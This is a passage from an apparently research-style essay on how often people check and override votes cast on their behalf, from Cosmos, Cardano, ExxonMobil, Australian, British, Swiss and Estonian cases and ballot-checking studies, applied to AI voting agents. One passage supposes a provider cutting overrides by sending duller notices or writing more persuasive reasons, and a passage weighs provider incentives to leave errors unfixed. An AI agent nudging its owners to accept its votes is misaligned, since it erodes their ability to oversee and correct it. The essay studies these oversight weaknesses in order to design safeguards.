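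Hess could not calculate an override rate from this without knowing how many accounts had staked tokens, how much voting power each had, and how their validators voted. Many holders may have voted the same way as their validator, which would not change the tally. Counting accounts can also mislead. Accounts cast about 49,000 votes for yes and 10,200 for no with veto, including repeat votes by people who changed their minds, but the veto side had enough tokens to win.

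A fierce dispute does not guarantee record turnout. Proposal 82 attracted more voters than the proposals just before it, and about 10% of its voters were voting for the first time, but some earlier proposals had drawn more than 70,000 voters. In *Validators and their governance participation* (Rennie, Watts and colleagues, 2023), validators reported that they had tried to involve the people staking with them in ordinary proposals but had received little response.

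Proposal 82 also shows that a default vote can change after a holder has checked it. About 3,300 ordinary accounts and 14 validators switched from yes to no with veto while the poll was open. When a validator switched, so did the default votes of its delegators who hadn't voted directly. A holder who checked in the first week and was happy with the validator's yes could have ended up voting no with veto. An AI agent that keeps reading the forum could also change its vote after its owner has checked it, so a preview is safe to rely on only if the agent warns the owner when its prediction changes.

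Some holders can't override at all. Many people stake through a cryptocurrency exchange that keeps custody of their tokens, and Rennie and colleagues found that such exchanges give customers no way to vote independently. They judged that few customers would vote independently even if they could, because those customers had chosen an exchange for convenience. That judgement is an informed guess by people who work with validators. Their survey had 19 valid responses from validators and related organisations and did not ask the customers.

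### A cap on inherited votes

An August 2026 draft, *[SIGNALING] [DRAFT] Introduce a Validator Governance Vote Power Cap*, would reduce the effect of inherited votes without requiring anybody to override. It describes direct voting by holders as limited, although it gives no figure, and proposes this rule for the votes a validator casts:

votes counted = validator's own tokens + the smaller of (inherited tokens, 5% of all staked tokens)

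With 300 million tokens staked, the cap would be 15 million. If a validator inherited 20 million and voted yes, only 15 million would count towards yes. The other 5 million would still count towards the quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid result, so the cap wouldn't make the quorum harder to reach. Direct votes would not be capped, so if people holding 5 million of the 20 million tokens voted for themselves, the validator would inherit only 15 million and all 20 million would count in full.

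A forum member objected that the rule would change almost nothing. Only three validators were above 5%, and two of them, the exchanges Coinbase and Upbit, never voted. The third, Kiln, would fall from 5.42% to 5%, a loss of about 1.3 million votes if 300 million tokens were staked. The draft's author replied that the Hub could start cautiously and lower the cap later. Another participant pointed out that the exchanges were staying out of votes "for now". If Coinbase began voting, the cap would limit its votes, which its customers might have no way to override.

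Other participants suggested 3.25% or 2%, and one asked for simulations showing how many past results each cap would have changed. Those simulations would be a better basis for choosing a cap than the draft's main argument for 5%, which is that it is a cautious start. An operator could avoid any cap by splitting its tokens among several validators. The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be a cap on the default votes cast by any one company's software, which would limit the damage if its agents made the same error.

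### Switching delegates on Cardano

On Cardano, another blockchain, holders of the token ADA can choose a representative to vote for them, but they can't override individual votes. Someone who disagrees with a vote has to switch to another representative or register as one. Registering requires a deposit of 500 ADA, about $80 in July 2026. Cardano is therefore better evidence of how often people revoke a delegation than of how often they override a single vote.

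Talmon and Elem (2026), in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, examined all 220,784 holders who chose a representative between September 2024 and August 2025. Of these, 208,160 (94.3%) never changed their choice. Switching costs only the standard network fee. It takes effect within five days, and proposals can stay open for about a month, so holders usually had time to leave a representative before a vote closed.

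Talmon and Elem attribute this to inertia and write that people stay even when their representative becomes inactive or stops sharing their views. Some representatives clearly did stop taking part, since only 551 of the 1,544 registered were active in March 2026. However, the count of people who stayed doesn't show how many had a reason to leave. Some were probably content, and people who chose a representative near the end of the period had only weeks to change their minds. Still, the figure shows that making it very easy to switch is not enough to make switching common.

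Keeping a delegate may do little harm if the delegate votes as most people would. Germany's Pirate Party used LiquidFeedback, online software that let members delegate their votes to one another and take a vote back by voting on the issue themselves. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling et al., 2015) found that a few members collected enough delegations to have great potential power, but they often voted with the majority and did not use their full power to change results. Members in the minority could still have their delegated votes cast against their views.

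### What carries over to AI agents

The Cardano figures suggest that owners of AI agents would rarely revoke them, even if doing so were easy. The Cosmos exchanges and Event Horizon's chat show that the right to override can depend on the company that sits between a person and the vote, which may not offer an override or may reserve the power to block one. The rates at which people vote directly or switch delegates are much harder to apply to AI agents.

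One reason is that validators don't vote by predicting what each holder wants. Rennie and colleagues report that some people choose a validator for financial returns and others for security, so the validator's political views may match theirs only by chance. An AI agent that has interviewed its owner should cast fewer votes its owner disagrees with. If 5% of people overrode votes in both systems, the votes cast for the other 95% would probably include more errors on Cosmos. But people who know an agent is personalized to them may trust it more and check it less.

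Wealth also matters, because in most DAOs, as on Cosmos, voting power depends on tokens, and a few people own a large share of them. *Toward Web 4.0*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of more than 370 proposals in two large DAOs, Compound and Uniswap, in which as few as three to five voters could decide most results. Small holders there have good reason to ignore a vote, and *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that a majority of token holders abstain altogether. Across 18 DAOs on Ethereum, holders had delegated only 17% of voting tokens on average. Low participation among small holders is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat a vote that counted equally with everyone else's, although in a national electorate the chance of deciding the result would also be tiny.

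Unequal wealth can also make overrides look more effective than they would be in a system with one vote per person. On Cosmos, a few large holders can take back much of a validator's inherited voting power by voting directly, even if thousands of smaller holders do nothing. With one vote per person, taking back the same share would require thousands of people to vote.

Human delegates also have an advantage over personal agents because many people share the same default vote and can see it. A validator casts one public vote for everyone who stakes with it, so an opponent who spots a bad vote can warn all of them at once. During Proposal 82, "no with veto" rose from 2.8% of votes in the first few days to over half of those cast on one day in the second week, as holders reacted to the dispute. Ana's agent votes only for her, and other people probably don't know what she would have wanted, so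 they can't tell her when its vote is wrong.

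## How often people override or veto in companies, elections and parliaments

Companies, elections and parliaments counted silence as a vote long before blockchains did. Some let people override a vote, as Ana did. Shareholders can replace the vote that their broker or their company's board would otherwise cast for them, and until 2016 Australians could replace a party's ranking of Senate candidates with their own. Britain and Switzerland have longer records of vetoes. Many British regulations stand unless a House of Parliament annuls them, and most Swiss laws take effect unless enough citizens demand a referendum.

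### Shares that brokers vote

Most individual investors in American companies hold their shares through a broker, which passes on the company's voting papers. If the owner has sent no instructions by the tenth day before the meeting, Rule 452 of the New York Stock Exchange lets the broker vote the shares on routine matters, chiefly the choice of auditor. An instruction from the owner overrides the broker's vote. On all other matters, the shares are not voted unless the owner sends instructions. These matters have included ordinary elections of directors since 2010, when the exchange stopped treating them as routine.

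*Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2022) used nearly complete American voting records and found that individual investors voted about 32% of the shares they owned. Turnout rose with the size of the holding and the expected benefit of winning, and fell with the effort involved, much as the inequality for Ana's override predicts. Some people voted even when they had practically no chance of affecting the result, so they presumably got satisfaction from voting itself. At the oil company ExxonMobil, individuals own nearly 40% of the shares, but only one in four of these shareholders votes, according to ExxonMobil's *Your shares, your say* (2025).

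True override rates must be lower than these turnout figures, because many people who send instructions choose what their broker would have chosen anyway. The results of ExxonMobil's May 2026 meeting, in ExxonMobil's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), do show how many shares the default covers:

| Item | Votes for (millions) | Votes against (millions) | Present but not voted, for lack of instructions (millions) |
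|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | 3,494 | 131 | 0 |
| Executive pay | 2,907 | 223 | 480 |
| Moving the company's legal home to Texas | 2,216 | 897 | 494 |
| Changing the retail voting programme | 710 | 2,305 | 480 |

The first row shows zero because brokers could vote on the auditor without instructions from the shares' owners. They did so for about 480 million shares, or 13% of the votes on that item. The same shares had no effect on the executive pay vote.

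### ExxonMobil's standing instruction

In September 2025 ExxonMobil offered its individual investors a Voluntary Retail Voting Program, which lets them give the company a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. The instruction can cover all matters, or all except contested director elections and any merger, acquisition or sale that needs shareholders' approval. It lasts until the shareholder cancels it.

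According to the law firm Skadden, lawyers had discussed the idea for years before the programme, calling it "client directed voting", and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, asked for views on it in 2010. One obstacle was an SEC rule that limits a proxy, the authority to vote someone else's shares, to a single meeting. Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* describes the tension between that rule and an instruction with no end date.

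Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Permits Groundbreaking Retail Shareholder Voting Program* (2025) explains ExxonMobil's argument that its programme respects the one-meeting limit because members can still vote at each meeting in the usual way, and that vote overrides the automatic one. On 15 September 2025 the SEC's staff replied that they would not recommend enforcement action. The argument requires that members be able to override the automatic vote, whether or not any of them do.

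Suppose Ana owned ExxonMobil shares and had given the company a standing voting instruction for all matters. Under the rules in ExxonMobil's 2026 proxy statement, the company would have cast her votes on 8 April, the day it published the proposals. She would then have had seven weeks until the meeting to vote differently, which is a long time by DAO standards. Her override would have applied only to the items she voted on at that meeting, and the standing instruction would have continued.

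She could easily have mistaken cancelling for overriding. If she had left the programme in late April because she disliked a proposal, her shares would still have been voted with the board in May unless she had also sent in a vote. Leaving would have revoked the authority only for meetings after that one.

Members receive the same voting papers as everyone else, plus a yearly reminder that they belong to the programme. The reminder tells them how the company voted their shares and how to leave, but it arrives after the meeting. Members who signed up for all matters get another reminder before a merger vote or a contested election. For an ordinary proposal, the only prompt members get before the meeting is the voting papers, which three quarters of individual investors already ignored.

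### The first vote under the programme

By 1 March 2026 more than 100,000 shareholders had joined. They held 119 million shares under the instruction for all matters and 31 million under the narrower one, together about 3.6% of the company. ExxonMobil's report of the meeting doesn't include the number of overrides. The company could presumably count them, since it knows which shares it voted, and any votes that members cast themselves replace those votes in the final tally.

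The Texas vote gives indirect evidence of how many members vote when the programme doesn't vote for them. Because the move was legally a merger, the programme didn't vote the 31 million shares under the narrower instruction, and the company told their owners to vote themselves. On this item, 13.9 million more shares were present but not voted than on executive pay and the other items where brokers needed the owners' instructions. If all of those extra shares belonged to members under the narrower instruction who did nothing, the owners of about 17 million of the 31 million shares, or 55%, did vote.

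That would be a high rate for individual investors, but several things could have raised or lowered it. Some members may have joined, left or sold shares after 1 March, and a few large holders could account for much of the 17 million. These members had also asked to keep the biggest decisions for themselves, and they knew their shares would go unvoted unless they acted. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the owners of the 119 million shares that the company did vote on the Texas move, because those shares would be voted even if their owners did nothing.

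No plausible number of overrides would have changed the results in 2026. The Texas move passed by 1.3 billion votes, more than ten times as many as the programme could have contributed. The programme's votes would matter more in a close contest, such as a fight over board seats. ExxonMobil lost a board fight in 2021, when shareholders elected three candidates the board had opposed.

### The dispute over whether members would override

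Several investors objected to the programme before its first meeting. As You Sow and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility asked the SEC to withdraw its staff's letter (As You Sow, *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote*, 2025). The first lawsuit, City of Hollywood (2025), followed in October and challenged an instruction that would last "in perpetuity".

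A second suit challenged the override directly. Boca Raton Police and Fire Fighters’ Retirement System's *Verified Shareholder Complaint for Violation of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025) calls the right to override or leave "illusory", because people who never bothered to vote are unlikely to make the effort to undo one. It adds that members authorise votes for directors whom nobody has yet named. *Boca Raton Police and Fire Fighters’ Retirement System v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, a page by the fund's lawyers, BFA, lists the case as pending.

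Evidence on defaults in pensions and electricity suggests the complaint is right about inertia. But it rests on the assumption that most members used to ignore the votes. Joining takes some action, and some members may be regular voters who always backed the board and wanted to avoid the paperwork. For them, the default would seldom be the wrong vote. Data on how members voted before they joined would help settle the question, but nobody has published any.

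New York City's Comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, objected to the lack of choice. The office called the existing arrangement "robo-voting" and proposed, on behalf of the police fund, that ExxonMobil also offer other standing instructions, such as following an independent voting policy or voting against management generally. ExxonMobil replied that its board could not lawfully solicit votes against its own recommendations, and that the Comptroller was free to set up a rival programme. The board also accused its critics of believing that shareholders "can't be trusted to make their own decisions" about joining or leaving.

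The proposal, which would have given the programme's members more options, received 23.5% of the vote. The board had recommended a vote against it, so the programme voted against it on behalf of its members, including those who had done nothing since joining. The programme could have supplied up to 150 million of the 2.3 billion votes against. Without those votes, support would have been about 25%, so they didn't decide the outcome.

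Like a Cosmos validator, ExxonMobil votes the same way for everyone it represents, so it should cast more wrong votes than an agent that predicts what Ana wants. But members of the programme know the rule in advance and can decide once whether to trust the board, while Ana would have to look at each prediction to know what her agent had decided.

### Party rankings in the Australian Senate

Australians elect senators by ranking candidates. From 1984 until 2016, a voter could write a single "1" in a party's box above a thick line on the ballot paper. The voter thereby adopted the party's ranking of every candidate, which the party had lodged with the electoral authorities beforehand. To replace that ranking, the voter had to number the candidates individually below the line, and New South Wales had 110 candidates in 2013.

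About 96.5% of voters that year accepted a party's ranking. Unlike Ana, they had all turned up and marked a ballot, since voting is compulsory in Australia, and they had chosen the party whose ranking they used. The default decided only where their vote would go if the party's own candidates won or dropped out of the count. That could still affect who won a seat. Small parties agreed to rank one another highly, and in Victoria in 2013 the Australian Motoring Enthusiast Party won a seat after receiving about 0.5% of first-choice votes. Few of the people whose votes ended up with its candidate can have known that their party's ranking would have that effect.

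The 2016 reform abolished the lodged rankings. Voters were now instructed on the ballot paper to number at least six parties above the line or at least 12 candidates below it. A vote above the line still followed each party's own ordering of its candidates, but it passed from one party to another only in the order the voter had numbered them. The share of people voting below the line rose from about 3.5% to 6.5%.

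Cutting the numbers a voter had to write from as many as 110 to 12 almost doubled the rate of voting below the line, but more than nine in ten people still left the order of candidates to the parties. Effort had deterred some voters, but most of the others probably had no view on individual candidates. The comparison is imperfect because the reform also made voting above the line more attractive to anyone who cared mainly about the order of the parties.

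Overrides became much more common where people had a reason to make them. In Tasmania, where voters already ranked individual candidates in state elections, about 28% voted below the line in 2016. Labor had placed Senator Lisa Singh sixth on its list, a difficult position to win from. Her supporters campaigned for people to vote for her directly, and she won a seat ahead of the candidate the party had placed fifth. Everyone could see Labor's list, so the campaign could give thousands of people the same instruction.

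### Regulations that stand unless Parliament objects

British ministers make much of the country's detailed law through statutory instruments, which are regulations issued under powers granted by an Act of Parliament. Most of the instruments that Parliament can vote on follow the negative procedure, which means they become or remain law unless the House of Commons or the House of Lords votes to annul them, normally within 40 days.

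Parliament almost never annuls an instrument. The Commons annulled an order on the price of paraffin in October 1979 but annulled nothing between 1980 and 2024. In the same period the Lords annulled one instrument, a set of rules for London's elections, in 2000. Including instruments that need Parliament's active approval, the two Houses rejected fewer than 20 of more than 150,000 between 1950 and 2015.

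Most of these instruments are technical, and members of Parliament may have had nothing against them. But the Commons also has trouble using its veto. The government usually has a majority and controls most of the timetable, so a member can propose an annulment and never get a debate. The Lords can force a vote, but its members are unelected and have generally held back from defeating the government on regulations. Neither House can amend an instrument, so a member who objects to one paragraph has to reject all of it.

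### The Swiss optional referendum

In Switzerland, citizens who object to a new federal law have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures. If they succeed, the law goes to a popular vote and takes effect only if a majority approves it. Otherwise, it takes effect without a vote. The right dates from 1874, when the requirement was 30,000 signatures.

Opponents have forced a vote on only about 7% of the laws open to challenge since then. Voters rejected roughly four in ten of those, so the veto has stopped about 3% of eligible laws. This is still hundreds of times the British rate, and some of the challenges have been major. In 2024, voters rejected a reform of occupational pensions and a plan to widen motorways.

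Signing a Swiss referendum petition takes less effort than overriding an AI agent's vote. Signers don't have to find the problem themselves, because a party, union or campaign group has already read the law and is collecting signatures in the street. Only 50,000 people, less than 1% of the Swiss electorate, have to sign before all voters get a direct question with no default answer.

### Whether the threat of a veto is enough

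Defenders of rarely used vetoes argue that vetoes affect legislation even when nobody uses them, because a government won't pass laws it knows its opponents would bring down. The Swiss political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that fear of referendums had led the Swiss government to consult every group strong enough to collect the signatures needed to force one, and to settle with those groups before a law was final.

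A lawmaker has reason to make such a concession if

p × d × V > K

where p is the chance that opponents force a vote, d is the chance that they then win, V is the value of the law to the lawmaker and K is the cost of the concession, which is assumed to remove the threat. For a disputed law, p might be 50%. With d at 40%, the chance of losing the law is 20%, so any concession that costs less than a fifth of the law's value is worth making.

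A low rate of use could equally mean that people are content or that the veto is so hard to use that nobody tries. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know whether lawmakers changed their behaviour when the threat of a veto became real.

In Switzerland, referendum defeats seem to have pushed those in power to make concessions. In the decades after 1874, the Catholic Conservatives, whom the governing Radicals had kept out of the national executive, used referendums to defeat one law after another. Voters rejected four measures on a single day in 1884. After another major defeat in 1891, the Radicals gave the Conservatives a seat in the executive. More recently, in 2021, 64% of voters rejected a law that would have let private companies issue electronic identity documents. Parliament then wrote a new law that put the state in charge, which had been the critics' main demand. Opponents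 forced a vote on that law too, and it passed in 2025 with 50.4%.

These cases show lawmakers giving way after losing, which is easier to observe than giving way in advance. Swiss governments may also consult widely for other reasons, such as the country's division into language groups and strong cantons. But the defeats make it plausible that lawmakers also give way in advance. In Britain the argument is much weaker. Parliamentary scrutiny has some effect, since ministers sometimes withdraw or correct an instrument after a committee criticises it. But a minister with a Commons majority has little reason to fear that the House will reject an instrument, which it has not done in decades.

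For a voting agent, the party that would have to anticipate overrides is the provider, the company that builds and runs it. The same reasoning says that the provider will fix an error in advance if

n × r × L > K

where n is the number of wrong votes the error causes, r is the correction rate, L is what each override costs the provider and K is now the cost of the fix. Suppose the software misreads 1,000 owners in the same way. With the 8.4% correction rate from the earlier example, 84 of them override. If each override costs the provider €2 in support time and lost goodwill, the total is €168. A fix that costs €5,000 isn't worth it. The provider would need to lose about €60 per override, or to have about 30,000 owners with the same problem.

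In practice L may be close to zero, because an override doesn't undo anyone else's default vote or lose the provider its customer. Owners could punish a bad provider by leaving, but on Cardano 94% of people never changed their representative even though switching was cheap. Event Horizon proposed treating continued use as a sign of satisfaction, and a provider that does this has no objections to anticipate from owners who stay silent.

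The Swiss threat also depends on organised opponents who read each law and can rally others against it. An outside group could do the same with personal default votes only if the provider published its agents' votes, at least as totals, and owners compared them with their own views.

A provider that feared overrides might reduce them without casting fewer wrong votes. It could send duller notices, write more persuasive reasons for its choices, or take more care over the owners who complain. Similarly, in Neidhart's account, the groups that win concessions are those able to collect signatures. People who never check their votes would benefit from the provider's caution only when the agent made the same errors for them as for people who do check.

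A DAO could copy the Swiss rule more closely by giving overrides a collective effect. For example, if 5% of one provider's users overrode the same vote, all its other users would have to answer the question themselves. In the earlier case where software misread 30 members, two overrides would be enough if those members were the provider's only users on that poll. With 300 users, it would take 15. The provider would have much more to lose from a shared error, because a few attentive people could suspend every default vote it had prepared on that question.

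It would also be open to abuse, because a group could override just to keep its opponents' agents from voting, knowing that many of the other owners would never answer. The Swiss system limits this danger because signatures only force a vote, in which the law's supporters can vote to keep it. A DAO would have the same protection only if enough owners answered when asked.

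## Whether people notice that a machine has recorded the wrong vote

To override or veto a vote, someone must first notice that something is wrong. Researchers have studied this most closely in polling places, where machines show voters a completed ballot to check. Most voters miss the error when the machine has recorded a wrong vote, even though they made their choices only minutes earlier and their task is much easier than checking an agent's prediction.

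### Altered ballots

Electronic voting machines usually end with a review screen that lists the voter's choices. Everett (2007), in *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines*, altered that screen in two mock elections. In the first, whole contests were missing from the list or added to it, and 32% of participants noticed. In the second, the screen showed candidates the participant hadn't chosen, and 37% noticed. Extra confirmation steps may not help. *Alternative Review Screen Design for Electronic Voting Systems* compared a review at the end of the ballot, a confirmation during voting, and a version with two confirmations. All three were about equally effective, although people spent longest on the review screen in the version with two confirmations.

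Many American polling places now use ballot-marking devices, touchscreen computers that print a paper ballot for the voter to check and put into a scanner. If the device prints the wrong name, a recount of the paper will confirm the wrong result, so only the voter can catch the error.

Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, set up mock polling places in two Michigan libraries. The researchers told 241 participants that they would be trying out a new type of voting machine. The review screen was accurate, but every printed ballot had one contest altered. Without prompting, 40% of participants looked over the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. In an exit survey, 7.8% identified the error, so very few participants had noticed it without reporting it.

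If everyone who reported the error was among those seen looking, about one in six of those who looked found it. The invented example of Ana's override assumed that half of those who saw the notice spotted the mismatch, which now seems too high.

Reminders alone had little effect. The University of Michigan's *Voters fail mock election, exposing voting machine flaws* (2020) reports that a sign above the scanner telling people to check their ballots was ineffective. When poll workers told people to check after voting, 14% on average reported the error. This rose to 73% among people who were also given a written list of candidates to vote for and kept to it. Bernhard and colleagues had the most success when they combined a list with a question at the scanner. In that version, 95% of people looked at their ballots and 86% reported the error, but only 21 people took part.

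People also caught more errors near the top of the ballot, where American ballots usually list the best-known contests. They may have remembered those choices better, or stopped reading partway down. If memory is the reason, a voting agent's owner would be more likely to notice a wrong vote on abortion than one on a committee's rules.

### Being able to check and choosing to

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, distinguished between whether voters can find an error and whether they look for one. In their mock election, 108 people used a device that showed their choices correctly on screen but changed some of them on the printout. Most people didn't examine the printout, but most of those who did found the changes. For *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022), Kortum's team required participants to compare the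 printout with the list they had voted from. The participants made 4 mistakes in 1,440 contests.

That is hard to reconcile with one in six in Michigan unless many of the voters recorded there as looking at their ballots only glanced at them. Observations from a real primary in Tennessee suggest that they may have. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* reports that about half the voters in Tennessee didn't inspect their printed ballots, and the rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests, or about a fifth of a second per contest. The observers were volunteers from a group opposed to ballot-marking devices, and they watched only two precincts. But even if they missed half the time voters spent looking, the true average of about eight seconds would still be too short to check 18 contests.

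Some voters don't realise that the printout needs checking. NIST, the American standards agency, published a study of 35 voters who had no strong habit of verifying printed ballots. The Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots* reports that some mistook the printout for a receipt. An agent's owner could easily make the same mistake with a message such as "your agent voted yes", because it looks like confirmation that nothing is left to do.

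In the same study, people with less education were more likely to check their ballots carefully. If this were also true of agents' owners, it would help the non-graduates whose choices the models in Brazil predicted less accurately. But 35 people are too few for the finding to be reliable.

When few people report errors, even a serious fault can look trivial to whoever runs the system. Bernhard and colleagues imagine a contest with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place, which gives the winner a lead of 10 votes at each. An attacker can wipe out that lead by switching 5 votes there. If voters correct a share r of the altered ballots, the attacker has to alter 5/(1 − r) of them for 5 to survive, and so

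complaints per polling place = 5r / (1 − r)

If voters correct 80% of altered ballots, each polling place gets 20 complaints, which might prompt an investigation. If they correct 20%, each gets 1.25. At the 6.6% rate found in the libraries, there would be about one complaint for every three polling places.

A voter who complains that a machine recorded the wrong vote cannot prove it, because officials have only the voter's word that the machine made the mistake (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020, *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*). A person who can override an AI agent's vote doesn't need to prove that it was wrong.

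### Checking and replacing votes in Estonia

Estonia has held binding elections online since 2005 and lets voters check their votes on a second device. After voting on a computer, the voter uses a phone app to scan a code on the screen. The app then fetches the vote from the election server and displays the chosen candidate. Voters can check up to three times within half an hour of voting, according to the State Electoral Office's *Checking of an i-vote*.

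Nearly 10% of online voters used the check in the 2024 European Parliament election, the highest share up to then, according to *I-voting* by RIA, the state agency that runs the election servers. The rest did not, even though they had just voted and could confirm their choice in moments.

A 10% checking rate does little to protect each person's vote, but it is very likely to expose a fault that affects many people. If a fault changes 50 votes and each voter has a 10% chance of checking, the chance that nobody checks is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so somebody will almost certainly see the wrong name. The 45 or so voters who don't check will learn of the fault only if someone who did reports it and officials tell everyone else.

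In the Australian state of New South Wales in 2015, people who had voted online could phone a service that read their vote back to them, and 1.7% did. The electoral commission announced that none of them had found anything wrong. More than a year later, it emerged that 10% of the attempts had retrieved no vote. According to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), the same error rate across all 280,000 online votes would have been enough to change at least one seat. Some callers may have mistyped a number, but the public had no reason to ask about the failed attempts because the commission's announcement had not disclosed them.

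Estonian officials handled a fault much better in 2023. Updates to the electoral roll hadn't reached the online system when voting opened, so some people who had moved house saw candidates for their old district. By the time officials fixed the problem, 63 affected people had voted, according to *Voter roll updates not in system by start of online voting* (2023), a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. Officials told them to vote again. Fifty-nine did so online and one on paper, according to *Votes without ballots* (2023), a report by an election observer. The Supreme Court of Estonia upheld the decision not to count the other three votes.

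That is a correction rate of 95%. These 63 people were keen enough to vote on the first morning, and they had until Saturday to vote again online. Still, the result suggests that most people will fix a vote once someone they trust tells them it is wrong. A voting agent's owner can't expect such a message very often, because a provider that knew which predictions were wrong would not cast votes based on them.

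Far fewer people replace their votes without being told to. Of the roughly 274,000 people who voted online in Estonia's 2021 local elections, 23,600 (about 9%) were repeat voters and almost 2,000 (0.7%) replaced their online vote with a paper one, according to ERR's *Almost 2,000 people 'canceled' e-vote with paper ballot*. These people were not necessarily correcting errors. Estonia allows repeat voting mainly so that someone who was pressured into a vote can undo it later, and others may have changed their minds.

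Checking on a second device also guards against a program that displays one vote and records another. Estonia's electoral committee had decided to allow voting by phone in the 2027 parliamentary election, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision in November 2026, according to ERR's *Estonia's top court overturns decision to allow mobile device voting* (2026). Online voters will therefore still vote on a computer and check on a phone. Event Horizon's users could see what their agents were doing only through the operator's own preview and history tab.

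### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice when someone switches an opinion they have just expressed. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected only about a quarter of the switches, and many explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

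In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tried the same trick on political opinions during a Swedish election campaign. Participants said how they intended to vote and filled in a survey on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. While they did so, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other coalition, then stuck it over the original. Participants explained their answers, including the altered ones, and the experimenter added up a score showing which coalition they were closer to.

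Participants noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the false overall score. When asked again how they would vote, up to 48% seemed open to switching coalitions, though this count is generous because it includes people who were undecided from the start.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered some of the participants' answers to political questions. They asked one group only to confirm the answers and another to also give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, both groups had moved towards the false answers, and the group that had given arguments had moved considerably further. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. Some participants may have noticed an alteration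 and said nothing out of politeness, but that wouldn't explain why their opinions later moved.

People who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking were better at correcting the altered answers, but people who were more involved in politics were not. This weakens the earlier assumption that people who open their agent's notices will be good at spotting errors because they are interested in the vote.

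Choice blindness could keep people from noticing errors in the notes a voting agent keeps about them. Suppose Ana told her agent in an interview that she was wary of paying for advertising, but the agent recorded that she was in favour. Showing her the notes might not reveal the error, because she could accept the recorded view as her own and even defend it. If the app then tried to improve its predictions by asking her why she supported paying for advertising, she might come to support it.

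It would also distort Event Horizon's idea of asking people after a vote whether their agent had represented them. Some owners would endorse the agent's vote even though they would have voted the other way if asked beforehand. Their answers would make the agent look more accurate than it was.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) measured this low-prevalence effect by having volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many images with nothing to find, people tend to give up sooner and are more willing to decide that nothing is there.

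Suppose the same miss rates applied to someone who checked every default vote:

| Wrong votes per 100 | Share of wrong votes missed | Wrong votes missed per 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.3 |

Fewer wrong votes go uncorrected when the agent is more accurate, but the owner also catches a smaller share of its errors. A wrong vote from the most accurate agent in the table is about twice as likely to go uncorrected as one from the agent that is wrong 10% of the time.

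Searching an image differs from reading a proposal, so these percentages are only illustrative. Psychologists have disagreed about the cause. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that people had been pressing "nothing here" too quickly. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted in other searches even when people could correct themselves.

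The effect also appears in professional work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers, compared with 12% when half of the cases had cancer. Unlike most people checking a vote on a grants budget, they had years of training and good reason to be careful.

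An accurate agent gives its owner less reason to check its votes, and its rare errors are harder to spot when she does. If Ana's agent casts 20 votes a year and is wrong once in 100, she will see a wrong vote about once every five years, after opening dozens of notices of correct votes. Airports keep their screeners alert by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images, and a provider could plant test errors for the same purpose.

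### When there is no choice to compare with

In all the ballot and survey experiments, people had given an answer before anyone changed it. But Ana has made no choice about the advertising, so she can't compare her agent's yes vote with her own view until she has read the proposal and made up her mind.

The detection rates are therefore probably too high for questions on which the owner has no view. They may be too low where she has one, because a notice about a single yes-or-no vote is easier to check than a ballot with 18 contests, and someone with firm views on abortion doesn't need a written list to know which way she would vote. On the many questions in between, she may have a vague leaning that the agent's answer can easily displace, even without the added effect of automation bias (accepting a machine's output in place of one's own judgement).

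The written list helped most in the libraries, and the nearest equivalent for an agent's owner would be a list of her own answers to each question. But Ana would not need an agent if she had to answer every question first. It would take her less effort to check each vote against something she has already said, quoted exactly to reduce the risk of choice blindness. If the notice said "Your agent voted yes to spending €40,000 on advertising" and quoted her as saying "I don't want us paying for ads", she could spot the conflict in seconds.

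A notice that quotes the voter's own statements would catch only votes that contradict something she has said. If the agent had that statement and interpreted it correctly, it would probably have cast the right vote. Most of its remaining errors would be on questions where she had said nothing that clearly applied, so the notice would have nothing useful to quote.

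## Whether people defer to the agent's judgement

Suppose Ana is vaguely against the advertising, but opens the notice and sees that her agent has voted yes. She might conclude that the agent has read the proposal more carefully than she has, and leave the vote alone. This automation bias can prevent an override even when the owner has begun to suspect a mistake. It appears in many experiments and in government offices, though people who know their subject and have a reason to care often do overrule a machine that is wrong.

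### Two kinds of error

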